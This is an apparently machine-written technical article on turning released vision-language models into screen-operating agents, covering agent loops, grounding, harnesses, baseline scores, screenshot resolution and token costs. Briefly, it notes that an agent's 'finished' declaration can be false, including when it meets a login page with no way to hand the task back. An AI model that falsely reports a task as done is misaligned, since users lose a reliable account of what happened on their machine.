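# Open computer-use agents built on released vision-language models

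## What a screen-operating agent is and how a released model becomes one

A screen-operating agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that works ordinary software through its graphical interface (GUI): the windows, buttons, menus and fields that people operate with mouse, keyboard or touch. A user gives it an instruction in plain language, such as "export the overdue invoices as a PDF", and the agent reads the screen, clicks and types until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. The approach is attractive because it can reach software that programming interfaces (APIs) don't cover. An API offers only the functions its makers chose to expose, and *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) noted early that most applications interact with people through a screen and many have no standard API.

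Some of these agents are commercial products whose workings only the company can inspect. Developers build the open ones from already published general models that can describe a photograph or read a chart.

### The released model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. CogVLM-17B, the open model that CogAgent is built on, has a typical design. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. An adapter converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, then processes the picture and text as one sequence and writes its answer one piece (a "token") at a time, each depending on everything before it. Each image patch also counts as a token. Text on screens is so small that the model needs a high-resolution image to read it, which greatly increases the number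 of tokens. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 256 tokens, while one of 1120 × 1120 pixels takes 6,400. Hong and colleagues therefore gave CogAgent a second, much smaller encoder for the high-resolution image.

The model outputs text, so a mouse click has to be written as text. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) took the simplest approach and had the model write coordinates as ordinary digits. For a phone screenshot and a request to view a new album, the right answer was "click (0.49, 0.40)", which means a click 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down.

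A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set in training and determine what it writes. Publishing them means putting files on a server. According to Qwen, the repository for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B holds the weights and some configuration files. The files for Qwen-CUA, a large agent from August 2026, total about 807 GB, and xlangai's model card, *Qwen-CUA*, suggests eight high-memory graphics processors to run them. Smaller models need much less. Alibaba claims that its Qwen3.8-27B runs on consumer hardware, and even on a laptop if the weights are stored at lower precision, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The Apache licence lets developers use, modify and redistribute that model commercially.

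Anyone with the model's files can also continue training it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted output more likely. A developer needs the weights, some examples and enough computing power, but not the original training data or the original developer's help. A customer using a hosted model can send inputs and read outputs, but can train the model only if the provider offers that option. Developers also don't have to train the whole model. Hong and colleagues first kept all of CogVLM's weights fixed and trained only their new module, which had 646 million parameters, or 3.5% of the total. They trained the other parts in later stages.

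The *base model* is the released model, with downloadable weights, that somebody builds an agent on. A *conversion* is any training or software added after release that turns the base model into a screen-operating agent.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. Surrounding software sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model writes a "thought", a few sentences about what is on the screen and what to do next, and then an action. The software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends that back. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, the report on an agent from ByteDance, put the model's part of this into one expression, which in a shorter notation reads:

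$$P(t_n, a_n \mid I, H_n, S_n)$$

Here $t_n$ and $a_n$ are the thought and the action at step $n$, and $I$ is the instruction. The history $H_n = (t_1, a_1, \dots, t_{n-1}, a_{n-1})$ holds every earlier thought and action, while $S_n = (o_{n-N}, \dots, o_n)$ holds only the current screenshot $o_n$ and the $N$ before it. Given $I$, $H_n$ and $S_n$, the model assigns a probability to each possible next thought and action. Two attempts at the same task can go differently because each thought and action is sampled from these probabilities.

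The expression keeps every old thought but drops old screenshots, because images would soon fill the input that the model can accept (Qin and colleagues give 32,000 tokens as a typical limit). So if an agent reads an invoice number in step 3 and needs it in step 30, the number may be available only if the model wrote it down. Later agents have room for more screenshots. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps up to 20. When there are more, its software replaces the oldest ten at once with a fixed line of text and leaves the thoughts and actions in place.

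A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the screenshots, thoughts and actions in one attempt at a task. The attempt ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when it reaches the *step budget*, the maximum number of actions or turns allowed.

At each step, the model chooses from a fixed set of actions. UI-TARS has seven that work on every device: click, drag, scroll, type, wait, finished, and a call for the user's help with things like logins. On a desktop it adds keyboard shortcuts, double click and right click. Newer agents have a wider range of actions. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that bypass the screen, and lets the model issue several actions at once. Batching saves time, but the model gets no new screenshot until the whole batch has run.

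### One task, step by step

Suppose a Word file is open in LibreOffice Writer and the agent is told to save it as budget-final.docx. The run below is invented, but its action strings follow the prompt template in *doubao-1.5-ui-tars* (2025), the documentation for the version of the agent hosted by Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service. The run omits the tags that the template puts around each pair of coordinates. Coordinates range from 0 to 1000 in both directions.

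| Step | On the screen | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The document, under its old name | "Save As" has a keyboard shortcut, so the File menu is unnecessary. | `hotkey(key='ctrl shift s')` |
| 2 | A "Save As" window with the old name selected | Typing will replace the selected name. | `type(content='budget-final.docx')` |
| 3 | The new name in the field | The name is correct. Press the Save button. | `click(point='650 700')` |
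| 4 | A box that offers to keep the Word format | The new name ends in .docx, so keep the format. | `click(point='540 560')` |
| 5 | The document, with the new name in the title bar | The title bar confirms the new name. | `finished(content='Saved as budget-final.docx')` |

Step 3 depends on *grounding*, which means turning a description such as "the Save button" into a position on the screen. Cheng and colleagues write it as $p(y \mid s, x)$, the probability of a location $y$ given a screenshot $s$ and a description $x$. A model with the right plan can still fail here, since a small error in the coordinates may put the click on Cancel. The coordinates must also be converted to pixels, so on a 1920 × 1080 display the point (650, 700) becomes pixel (1248, 756). SeeClick uses fractions, Qwen-CUA a grid of 0 to 999 and CUA-Master one of 0 to 1000, so software written for one agent will misplace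 the clicks of another unless somebody adapts it.

An older kind of automation, a script that replays fixed clicks, would have stopped at step 4 because it has no provision for a box its author did not foresee. The agent gets a screenshot of the box and can respond to it. The "finished" in step 5 is text from the model and may be wrong. xlangai warns users of Qwen-CUA that a declaration of success proves nothing about the state of the machine. Volcengine's desktop template has no action for calling the user, so an agent that runs on it and reaches a login page has no listed way to hand the task back except to declare it finished.

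### Two ways of training

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer trains the model on recorded inputs paired with the desired outputs, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more probable. For an agent, the input is an instruction with its screenshots, and the output is the thought and action that a person or another model supplied at that step.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a program or a judge scores the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. The developer needs a way to check whether the task was done correctly, but doesn't have to supply the correct clicks.

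XLANG, the laboratory behind the agent OpenCUA, made its models by supervised fine-tuning of published Qwen and Kimi models. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes training the late-2026 agent NorthCUA with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning comes first because the model needs some competence before reinforcement learning can improve it. The reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, and if every attempt scores zero, there is no better one to learn from.

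### Planner, grounding model and harness

A decision to click has two parts, what to do and where to do it. *SpiritSight Agent* (2025) formally separates them into a step in words, "Click on the login button", and then the action with its coordinates, CLICK(132, 243). An *end-to-end agent* is one model that does both. A *composite agent* uses a *planner* to decide the next step in words and a separate grounding model to find the place on the screen.

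Qin and colleagues, whose own agent is end-to-end, argue that modular systems depend on workflows and prompts written by experts and tend to break on unfamiliar tasks. They concede that the end-to-end design has a drawback too, which is that its training data is harder to collect. A separate module can be trained on data that is fairly easy to gather, while an end-to-end agent needs recordings that combine perception, reasoning, memory and action, and few people had been making them. For someone judging what a base model could become, an important advantage of the modular design is that its owner can quickly replace the planner with a better one, without training anything.

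Either kind of agent needs a *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its observations, offers it actions and tools, and runs the loop. xlangai states that the published weights are only one part of an agent. The harness has to capture screenshots, assemble the history, check each action and execute it, hold back sensitive actions for approval, and verify the outcome. It also drops old screenshots, so this does not happen when someone downloads Qwen-CUA and runs the model alone.

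The choice of harness can change what the agent is able to do. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) added a command line and a file editor to its harness, which let the model edit a spreadsheet file without opening a spreadsheet program. *StateAct* describes a harness that prioritizes the program's state over the picture of it. It reports that moving one 31-billion-parameter model into this harness raised the model's score from 66.9 to 81.1 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop. The figure is self-reported and the model is internal, so outsiders would find the result hard to repeat. If it is even roughly right, a score reflects the harness as well as the model's weights.

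### From CogAgent to the agents of late 2026

This line of agents began in December 2023 with CogAgent, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. SeeClick, built on Alibaba's Qwen-VL, followed in January 2024, and OS-Atlas in October of that year. ShowUI appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. ByteDance published UI-TARS in January 2025, trained from Qwen2-VL in sizes of 7 and 72 billion parameters. OpenCUA came out in August 2025 with a public collection of 22,500 recorded human tasks, and EvoCUA, from the Chinese company Meituan, came out around the turn of the year. Newer base models were also being released, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which SemiAnalysis dates to mid-February 2026. By June, the Holo3 family had reached *Holo3.1*, with versions as small as 0.8 billion parameters. Qwen-CUA followed in August and was unusual in that the Qwen team itself helped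 build it. In October, *OpenGCUA* (2026) proposed a broader class of agent that chooses for itself between the screen and code. CUA-Master, with 27 billion parameters, and NorthCUA were released in November. NorthCUA's three models, of 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters, all start from Qwen3.5.

The NorthCUA report came out about nine months after the largest Qwen3.5 model was released. A developer's *release-time assessment*, meaning the capability and safety tests it reports when it publishes a model, cannot cover an agent that other people build from that model months later. Such an agent may be far more capable than its base model. By XLANG's figures, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed at most 3.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, and the OpenCUA model trained from it reached 34.8%. How much does a conversion add to what was known about the base model at its release, and how close does the resulting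 agent come to running real software unsupervised? The higher score may partly reflect skill added by training and partly ability that the base model already had but that the first tests, with their own prompts and harness, failed to bring out.

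## Record what the base model could do and what was tested at its release

To measure what a conversion adds, a builder needs to know what the base model could already do. This information can come from the report the developer published with the weights or from someone else's run of the unmodified model, but for one widely used base model these two sources differ by a factor of nearly two. A builder who wants to claim an improvement should therefore also run the base model before training, in the same harness the finished agent will use.

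### What the developers tested

A release document should state whether the developer tested how well the model operates a screen, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether it has hazardous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. It should also state whether the model had tools during the tests, because a score obtained with tools reflects the model and the tools together, and the tools don't come with the weights.

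"Screen operation" can refer to different tests. In the easiest, the model sees a still screenshot and has to locate a button. In an offline test, the model gets a step from a recorded task, and its action is compared with the one in the recording. In a live test, the model has to complete a task on a real device or a virtual machine, which makes this the only test that shows whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

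Alibaba's Qwen is the natural model series to follow because SeeClick started from Qwen-VL, UI-TARS from Qwen2-VL, and OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these models. Its abstract mentions tests of image captioning, question answering, locating objects in images, and dialogue, but none on screens.

A year later Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, presented the next generation as able to operate phones and robots, and tested it offline on recorded phone tasks. The 72-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action (tap, type or swipe) 89.6% of the time. It got the whole action right, including the place to tap or the text to type, 72.1% of the time, against 35.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That sounds close to usable, but a task takes many actions. If a task needs ten correct actions in a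 row and errors are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$0.721^{10} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. The assumptions are crude, since a live agent can sometimes undo a wrong tap and many tasks have more than one route. Still, the calculation shows why a high score per action says little about finished tasks.

The Qwen2-VL release paper reports a phone score but no desktop score. Five months later, the Qwen team reported that Qwen2-VL-72B scored 2.42% on OSWorld, the original version of the live Ubuntu test, as a comparison for its next model. ByteDance had already released UI-TARS by then, so anyone relying on the release paper in January 2025 had no desktop score for the base model to compare with UI-TARS. A developer's later reports are worth checking because they often contain the missing baseline.

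The next report, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), includes all three kinds of screen test. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found the right element in 87.1% of cases on ScreenSpot, which uses still screenshots, and in 43.6% on the harder ScreenSpot Pro, up from 1.6% for its predecessor. In live tests, it completed 35% of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld and 8.83% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld. The team concluded that the model can function as an agent in real and dynamic environments. That conclusion is generous given the OSWorld result, although Anthropic's Claude, the best model in the comparison, completed only 14.9% of those tasks.

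With *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) the live tests extended to Windows, and the team published scores for every size of model.

| Base model and source | Screen operation | Refusals | Hazardous capabilities | Tools during tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, Bai and colleagues | None named in the abstract | None named in the abstract | None named in the abstract | None named in the abstract |
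| Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues | Offline, on phones | No test among the results | No test among the results | Yes, in function-calling and robot tests |
| Qwen2.5-VL, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* | Still screenshots; offline on phones; live on phone and Ubuntu | No test among the results | No test among the results | None mentioned for its own live screen tests |
| Qwen3-VL, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Still screenshots; live on phone, Ubuntu and Windows | No test among the benchmarks listed | No test among the benchmarks listed | Yes, in some image-detail tests; none marked for screen tests |

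The screen column fills up over two years while the two safety columns stay empty. An empty cell doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, since the developer may have kept the results private or published them in a separate model card. But to find out whether training weakened the model's refusals, a builder needs the untouched base model's refusal rate for comparison. These results don't include it, so the builder has to measure it, using the same requests that the finished agent will face.

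The three image tests in the "alignment" section of the Qwen3-VL results measure how well the model follows complicated instructions, how well it converses about images, and how often it claims to see things that aren't there. None of them includes harmful requests. The word "alignment" could mislead a hurried reader, because in AI safety it usually refers to whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values.

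*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* states that the developers included "security-related queries" in the training data and discarded question-and-answer pairs that could lead to harmful outputs. They applied a similar filter for Qwen3-VL. Such filtering may well make a model more cautious, but the reports don't measure its effect on refusals.

As for the tools column, Wang and colleagues ran their function-calling tests through Qwen-Agent, a software framework from the same company. In function calling, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and software carries it out. Qwen2-VL-72B picked the right function 93.1% of the time but filled in the arguments exactly right only 53.2% of the time. No public test of function calling with images existed, so the team built its own, which makes the result difficult for outsiders to check. For a test with a simulated household robot, the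 team added a separate model that outlines objects in pictures.

On V\*, a test of small details in large images, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 93.7 with tools and 85.9 without. The difference also reflects a change of variant, because the score with tools comes from the "Instruct" variant, which answers directly, and the score without them comes from the "Thinking" variant, which reasons at length first. The team attributes a consistent gain of about 5 points on this test to tools. Someone who runs the downloaded weights without the tools should not expect 93.7.

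Tools can also distort comparisons between models. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes live tests in which some of the competing models used Set-of-Mark, which adds visible labels to the elements on a screenshot so that a model can name a label instead of working out coordinates. Qwen2-VL-72B completed 6% of AndroidWorld with this help. Its successor completed 35% without it, so the improvement between generations is, if anything, larger than the difference between those scores.

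### The untouched models on a live desktop

In July 2025 the team behind OSWorld ran several base models, without any conversion, on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, an August 2026 copy of the team's results, lists the scores. With a step budget of 100, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5.0% of the 369 tasks (about 18), Qwen2.5-VL-32B 3.9% (about 14) and Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL-A3B 10.3% (about 38). The models worked only from the screen, without the accessibility tree (the operating system's structured list of on-screen elements), and could not write code instead of clicking.

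The developer's own figure for Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 8.83%. Could the difference be luck? Each July score comes from one run, and a model that samples its actions will not finish exactly the same tasks twice. Suppose that the model completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, that attempts are independent, and that there are $n$ tasks with average probability $\bar p$. The variance of the score is then

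$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

With $n = 369$ and $\bar p = 0.05$, the standard deviation is at most 1.1 percentage points. It is at most 1.5 for a score of 8.83%, and at most 1.9 for the difference between two such runs. The observed difference of 3.8 points is about twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The two Qwen models' July scores are only 1.1 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce, so these scores are not enough to rank the models.

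The step budget is also a poor explanation for the difference in scores. In the OSWorld team's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 4.4% with 15 steps and 5.0% with 100. The developer reported 8.83% without stating a step budget, but a larger budget is unlikely to have doubled the score.

The developer published its score in February, before the repaired version of the test existed, and repairs to tasks and to the programs that check them can raise or lower a score. The remaining possible explanation is the prompts and the harness, which can greatly lower the score of an otherwise capable model.

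Coordinates are the easiest example, because the Qwen team changed its convention twice. The team trained Qwen2-VL to give positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL it switched to pixels of the image the model receives, arguing that this teaches the model the true size of things. For Qwen3-VL it returned to the 0 to 1000 scale, because that works better across different resolutions and is easier for other software to use.

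Suppose a Save button sits at pixel (1248, 756) on a 1920 × 1080 display, and the harness halves each screenshot's width and height to save tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's correct answer is then roughly (624, 378), and the harness should double both numbers to hit the button. If it instead treats them as thousandths of the screen's width and height, it clicks at (1198, 408), about 350 pixels too high. If it treats them as display pixels, it misses by even more. In both of these cases, the log shows a failed click even though the model located the button correctly. Qwen2.5-VL also needs images whose sides are multiples of 28 pixels, so the harness has to reverse a further small resizing step.

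The format of the actions also matters. The Qwen team converted its recorded tasks for Qwen2.5-VL into function calls with one shared set of actions for phones, websites and desktops. If a harness uses other action names, or expects Python code instead, the model has to express what it learned in an unfamiliar format. It may then write something the harness can't execute, and the attempt fails for a reason unrelated to how well the model reads the screen.

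None of this shows that the July run contained such a mistake. The leaderboard lists step budgets and extra input channels but not prompts or coordinate handling, and the developer's report doesn't give its OSWorld prompt either. Without these details, nobody can tell how much of the 3.8-point difference came from the changed tasks and how much from the changed software.

OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model reached 34.8% from a base that scored 3.9%. The developer's report can't be used to check that baseline because it covers Qwen2.5-VL only in sizes of 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. If the July run understated the 32B model by the same proportion as the 72B model, the true baseline would be about 7%, and the gain would still be 28 points, down from 31. A better harness than either team used might have raised the baseline further, but only an experiment on the base model could establish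 by how much.

### How the starting point moved

By the end of 2025, builders could start from very different base models, including those in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. These are the developer's own OSWorld scores for them. The two models marked "A3B" and "A22B" use only 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for each token.

| Qwen3-VL model | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 19.0 | 17.0 |
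| 4B | 31.4 | 26.2 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| 30B-A3B | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| 32B | 41.0 | 32.6 |
| 235B-A22B | 38.1 | 31.6 |

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored twice as high as the 72-billion-parameter model had in February of the same year. The 8B model, as released, almost matched the 34.8% that OpenCUA-32B had reached through conversion a few months earlier. The section on agents gives no step budget for these scores, so the comparison is rough, but the differences from the previous generation are far too large for step budgets to explain.

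A baseline has to name the exact model. In the table, the 32B Thinking variant beats the 32B Instruct variant by 8.4 points. A developer who trains from the Thinking variant but quotes the Instruct score as the starting point could credit the conversion with that difference. The 32B Thinking model also beats the 235B one on OSWorld and, by 42.9 to 32.1, on WindowsAA, the Windows test, so the largest model is not the best one to start from.

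The training before release changed. The Qwen3-VL team collected screen data from desktops, phones and websites, produced multi-step trajectories with an automated system whose output people spot-checked, and added written reasoning to teach the model to plan and correct itself. Makers of open agents do much the same work after release. Work done before release counts towards the base model's performance, so a later team may do equally good work and show a smaller gain.

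Training on agent data does not guarantee a high starting score. Qwen2.5-VL's training included screenshots, recorded multi-step tasks and explanations of each step, yet the model failed more than 90% of desktop tasks. A release document that mentions agent training but gives no live score therefore does not establish the model's starting score.

Independent results are consistent with the developer's. On Yutori's leaderboard, the best score for a general model from Alibaba or Moonshot AI in July 2025 was Kimi-VL-A3B's 10.3%. Qwen3-VL-Flash reached 41.6% in October 2025 with 100 steps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% in April. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 73.3% in May and MiniMax M3 75.2% in June. Each of the five later scores comes from a single run without an accessibility tree or code actions.

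These newer models may not all be available to convert. Wang and colleagues state that the three Qwen2-VL models have open weights, and the Qwen team released the six Qwen3-VL sizes above in both variants. "Flash" is not one of those six, so its 41.6% is a poor baseline for someone training a downloaded Qwen3-VL, who should use the score of the exact model and variant instead. The leaderboard has no column for weights or licences, and its "general model" label doesn't reliably identify open base models, since it covers Anthropic's closed Claude models and also EvoCUA, which is itself a conversion. A leaderboard entry doesn't establish that Kimi K2.5 or the later models have released weights, so anyone planning to convert one would need to find the weight files and check their licence.

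Other base models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen3.5, have no row there. All three NorthCUA models start from Qwen3.5, so measuring what NorthCUA's training added requires a score for the matching Qwen3.5 model, either from its developer or from a new run, preferably in NorthCUA's own harness.

Starting points this far apart also make gains hard to compare in percentage points. A base model at 3.9% leaves room for 96 points of improvement, and one at 63.3% for fewer than 37. One remedy is to report the share of failures that the conversion removed. With a base score $s_0$ and a final score $s_1$, both as fractions, this is

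$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

OpenCUA-32B eliminated (0.348 − 0.039) / 0.961, or 32%, of its base model's failures. A conversion that eliminated the same share from a model scoring 63.3% would reach about 75%, a rise of only 12 points. Comparing shares may still understate the later team's work, because the tasks that a stronger model fails are probably harder.

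## Give the model a readable view of the screen

Before training anything, a builder should check the screenshots the model receives. A base model may score badly on a desktop only because the surrounding software shrank the screenshots until the buttons were illegible, and training can't restore that lost detail.

Qin and colleagues give the example of a 10 × 10 pixel icon on a 1920 × 1080 screen. The icon covers about 0.005% of the screen. According to Wang and colleagues, most vision-language models before 2024 resized every image to one fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, which would shrink the icon to about one pixel wide and two high. Shrinking an image this much makes toolbar icons unreadable, though a dog that fills much of a photograph is still recognizable.

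Larger images take more computation. Every layer of the language model compares each token with the others, a step called self-attention. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many tokens and about sixteen times as many comparisons.

### CogAgent's second image branch

Hong and colleagues observed that a 224 × 224 image shows the layout of a screen well enough and loses mainly the text, and that models specialised in reading documents work well with far fewer numbers per token than general models use. CogAgent can therefore use a small second encoder for a sharper copy of the screen. CogVLM's original encoder, with 4.4 billion parameters, handles a 224 × 224 copy of each screenshot and passes 256 tokens to the language model. The second encoder has only 0.3 billion parameters and handles a 1120 × 1120 copy, which it divides into 6,400 patches. These patches stay outside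 the main sequence, whose tokens draw information from them through an extra step, called cross-attention, in each layer of the language model.

Write $L_{lo}$ and $L_{hi}$ for the numbers of low- and high-resolution patches, $L_T$ for the number of text tokens, and $D$ for the width of each kind of attention. The cost of attention in the language model is then roughly proportional to

$$(L_{lo}+L_T)\,L_{hi}\,D_{cross} + (L_{lo}+L_T)^2 D_{dec}$$

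with the second branch, and to $(L_{hi}+L_T)^2 D_{dec}$ if all 6,400 patches go into the main sequence. CogAgent uses $D_{cross} = 1024$ and $D_{dec} = 4096$. With 244 text tokens, the second branch makes attention about 42 times cheaper.

The reduction in computation for the whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the total. Hong and colleagues measured 12.6 trillion operations per pass for CogAgent, compared with 29.1 trillion for the original CogVLM on a much lower-resolution 490 × 490 image. The time per training step fell by less, from 6.4 to 5.2 seconds.

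With the same training data, switching from 490 × 490 to the two-branch design raised the score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 59.8 to 74.1. The score on Mind2Web, which uses recorded website tasks, rose only from 40.7 to 41.4. Adding web pages and grounding examples to the training data then raised the Mind2Web score to 54.2, so training data mattered far more than the sharper picture for operating websites. However, Mind2Web narrowed each choice to ten candidate elements, which may have made fine detail less important than it would be on a real screen.

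Hong and colleagues acknowledge that CogAgent's coordinates are imprecise and that it can't process several images. Its only record of earlier screens is therefore a written list of its previous actions.

### Input of any size

Qwen2-VL, released in 2024, took the simpler approach of dropping the fixed image size. Older image encoders learned a separate marker for each position in a grid of fixed dimensions. Wang and colleagues replaced these markers with a calculation based on each patch's row and column, so the encoder accepts a grid of any shape. To limit computation, a small network then merges each 2 × 2 block of 14-pixel patches into one token, which covers 28 × 28 pixels. The number of tokens therefore grows with the size of the image.

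The test compared fixed token counts with variable ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. InfoVQA consists of questions about infographics, and OCRBench scores text recognition out of 1,000.

| Tokens per image | InfoVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|
| 64, fixed | 28.9 | 572 |
| 576, fixed | 65.7 | 828 |
| 1,600, fixed | 75.0 | 824 |
| 3,136, fixed | 77.3 | 786 |
| Variable, 1,924 on average | 75.9 | 866 |

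At 64 tokens per image, infographics are mostly unreadable. But more tokens don't always help, since OCRBench scores fall at the highest fixed setting. Wang and colleagues think this happens because enlarging very small images too much makes them unlike anything in the training data. The sensible default is to send the screenshot at its original size and check that no pixel limit in the image-processing settings shrinks it first.

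CogAgent's second branch is now mainly of historical interest, because later base models accept images at variable resolution. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) finds that Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL kept both the variable input and the 2 × 2 merging of earlier Qwen models but changed the encoder. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, restricts most comparisons between patches to small windows, so large images take less computation to encode. Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL also takes images at their own resolution. UI-TARS and OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model inherited variable input from their Qwen bases, so their developers did not have to build a new image branch.

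### How many past screens fit

At one token per 28 × 28 pixels, a full-HD screenshot costs

$$\frac{1920 \times 1080}{28 \times 28} \approx 2{,}645 \text{ tokens}$$

The exact number varies slightly because the software rounds the image's sides to whole tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the same formula for Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. For Qwen3-VL, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, one token covers 32 × 32 pixels.

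| | 28 × 28 pixels per token | 32 × 32 pixels per token |
|---|---|---|
| One full-HD screenshot | 2,645 | 2,025 |
| Five full-HD screenshots | 13,200 | 10,100 |
| Full-HD screenshots that fill 32,000 tokens | 12 | 15 |
| One 4K screenshot (3840 × 2160) | 10,580 | 8,100 |

Five full-HD screenshots therefore take about 13,000 tokens, or 41% of a 32,000-token context (the most input the model can accept at once). Text takes far fewer tokens. If a thought and an action together take 100 tokens, the remaining 19,000 could hold nearly 190 steps.

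Qin and colleagues tested UI-TARS with five past screenshots. Their formula adds the current one, and six full-HD images would fill half the context. At step 50, the model has the screenshots from steps 45 to 50 and only its own notes on the first 44. If it misread a digit in step 3, the wrong digit stays in the notes, and the model no longer has the screenshot that could correct it. The agent can reopen the earlier window, but that uses steps. A builder can reduce the problem by training or prompting the model to copy names, numbers and file paths into its thoughts as soon as they appear.

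Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ShowUI*, trained their agent with and without past screenshots. On recorded phone tasks, the share of correct actions rose from 68.3% to 70.0% when the model had past screenshots as well as past actions. On recorded web tasks, the gain was between 0.3 and 1.1 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that phone tasks benefit more because they often switch between apps, whereas a web page tends to look much the same from one step to the next. These tests probably understate the value of past screenshots on a live computer, where an agent also has to notice and undo its own mistakes.

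Newer agents keep more screenshots. Qwen-CUA's limit of 20 would take about 40,000 tokens at full HD and Qwen3-VL's rate, which is more than UI-TARS's entire context. Its software discards the oldest ten at once, so the number available varies between 11 and 20. A task of 100 steps still produces more screenshots than Qwen-CUA can keep.

### Skipping repeated patches

Much of a screen is blank, so ShowUI, which Lin and colleagues built on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, groups neighbouring patches whose colours are nearly identical. Each connected group counts as one region. A screenshot of 1344 × 756 pixels has 1,296 tokens before this grouping. These form 291 regions on a Google search page and 986 on a dense page in the text editor Overleaf.

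Merging each region into a single token destroys the information about where things are, so Lin and colleagues instead skip a random part of the tokens in each region during training. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and a patch that forms a region of its own, such as a small icon, is never skipped. The researchers compared the methods on ScreenSpot.

| Method | Average image tokens per layer | ScreenSpot, all tokens at test time | ScreenSpot, reduced tokens at test time |
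|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1,344 | 70.8 | – |
| Merge each region | 853 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| Skip tokens at random | 942 | 65.3 | 56.2 |
| Skip tokens within regions | 947 | 70.4 | 64.9 |

Skipping within regions made training 1.5 times as fast in this experiment and lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The paper's headline figures are slightly different, at 33% fewer redundant tokens and a 1.4-fold speed-up. Skipping tokens when the model is in use, as well as in training, lowers the score by about six points, which Lin and colleagues attribute to lost resolution. Skipping in every second layer also gave a better score than skipping in all 28 layers (70.5 versus 65.7).

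The finished ShowUI model reached 75.1% on ScreenSpot after training on 256,000 examples, a strong result for its size in 2024. Later work uses the same idea, including *FocusUI* (2026), which also selects image tokens while preserving their positions.

### Cropping and zooming during a task

A harness can also give the model a closer look without any training. In *DiMo-GUI* (2025), the model first predicts a location on the full screenshot. The harness crops the area around that point and asks the model again, and it repeats this until two successive answers lie close together. It must convert the final answer back to full-screen coordinates.

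*Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated cropping raised the grounding model UI-Venus-72B's score from 61.9 to 73.1 on ScreenSpot Pro, which uses large screenshots of professional software.

It would be natural to credit the extra pixels, but an experiment in *AdaGround* (2026) points to a different cause. It varied enlargement and cropping separately:

| Change to the input | ScreenSpot Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 |
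|---|---|---|
| Whole screen at four times the area | +0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| Crop without the enlargement | +8.1 points | −3.5 points |

Enlarging the whole screen used 2.2 times as many image tokens, and neither of its two small effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cropping helped on the large screens, probably largely because it removed wrong candidates from view. It made results worse on the smaller and simpler screenshots of ScreenSpot-v2, because a crop also removes the surroundings needed to distinguish one "Delete" button from another. So once a model receives the screenshot at full size, enlarging it further is unlikely to help much.

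The remedy is to zoom selectively. In *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026), zooming every time scored 0.916 on ScreenSpot-v2, while zooming only when needed scored 0.945. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) samples several answers to the same request and crops the screenshot when they disagree. *AdaGround* instead checks after zooming whether to keep the new answer. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, its first stage triggered a zoom in 92.5% of ScreenSpot-v2 cases, but it kept the zoomed answer in only 60.8%, and so scored no worse than a single look at the screen.

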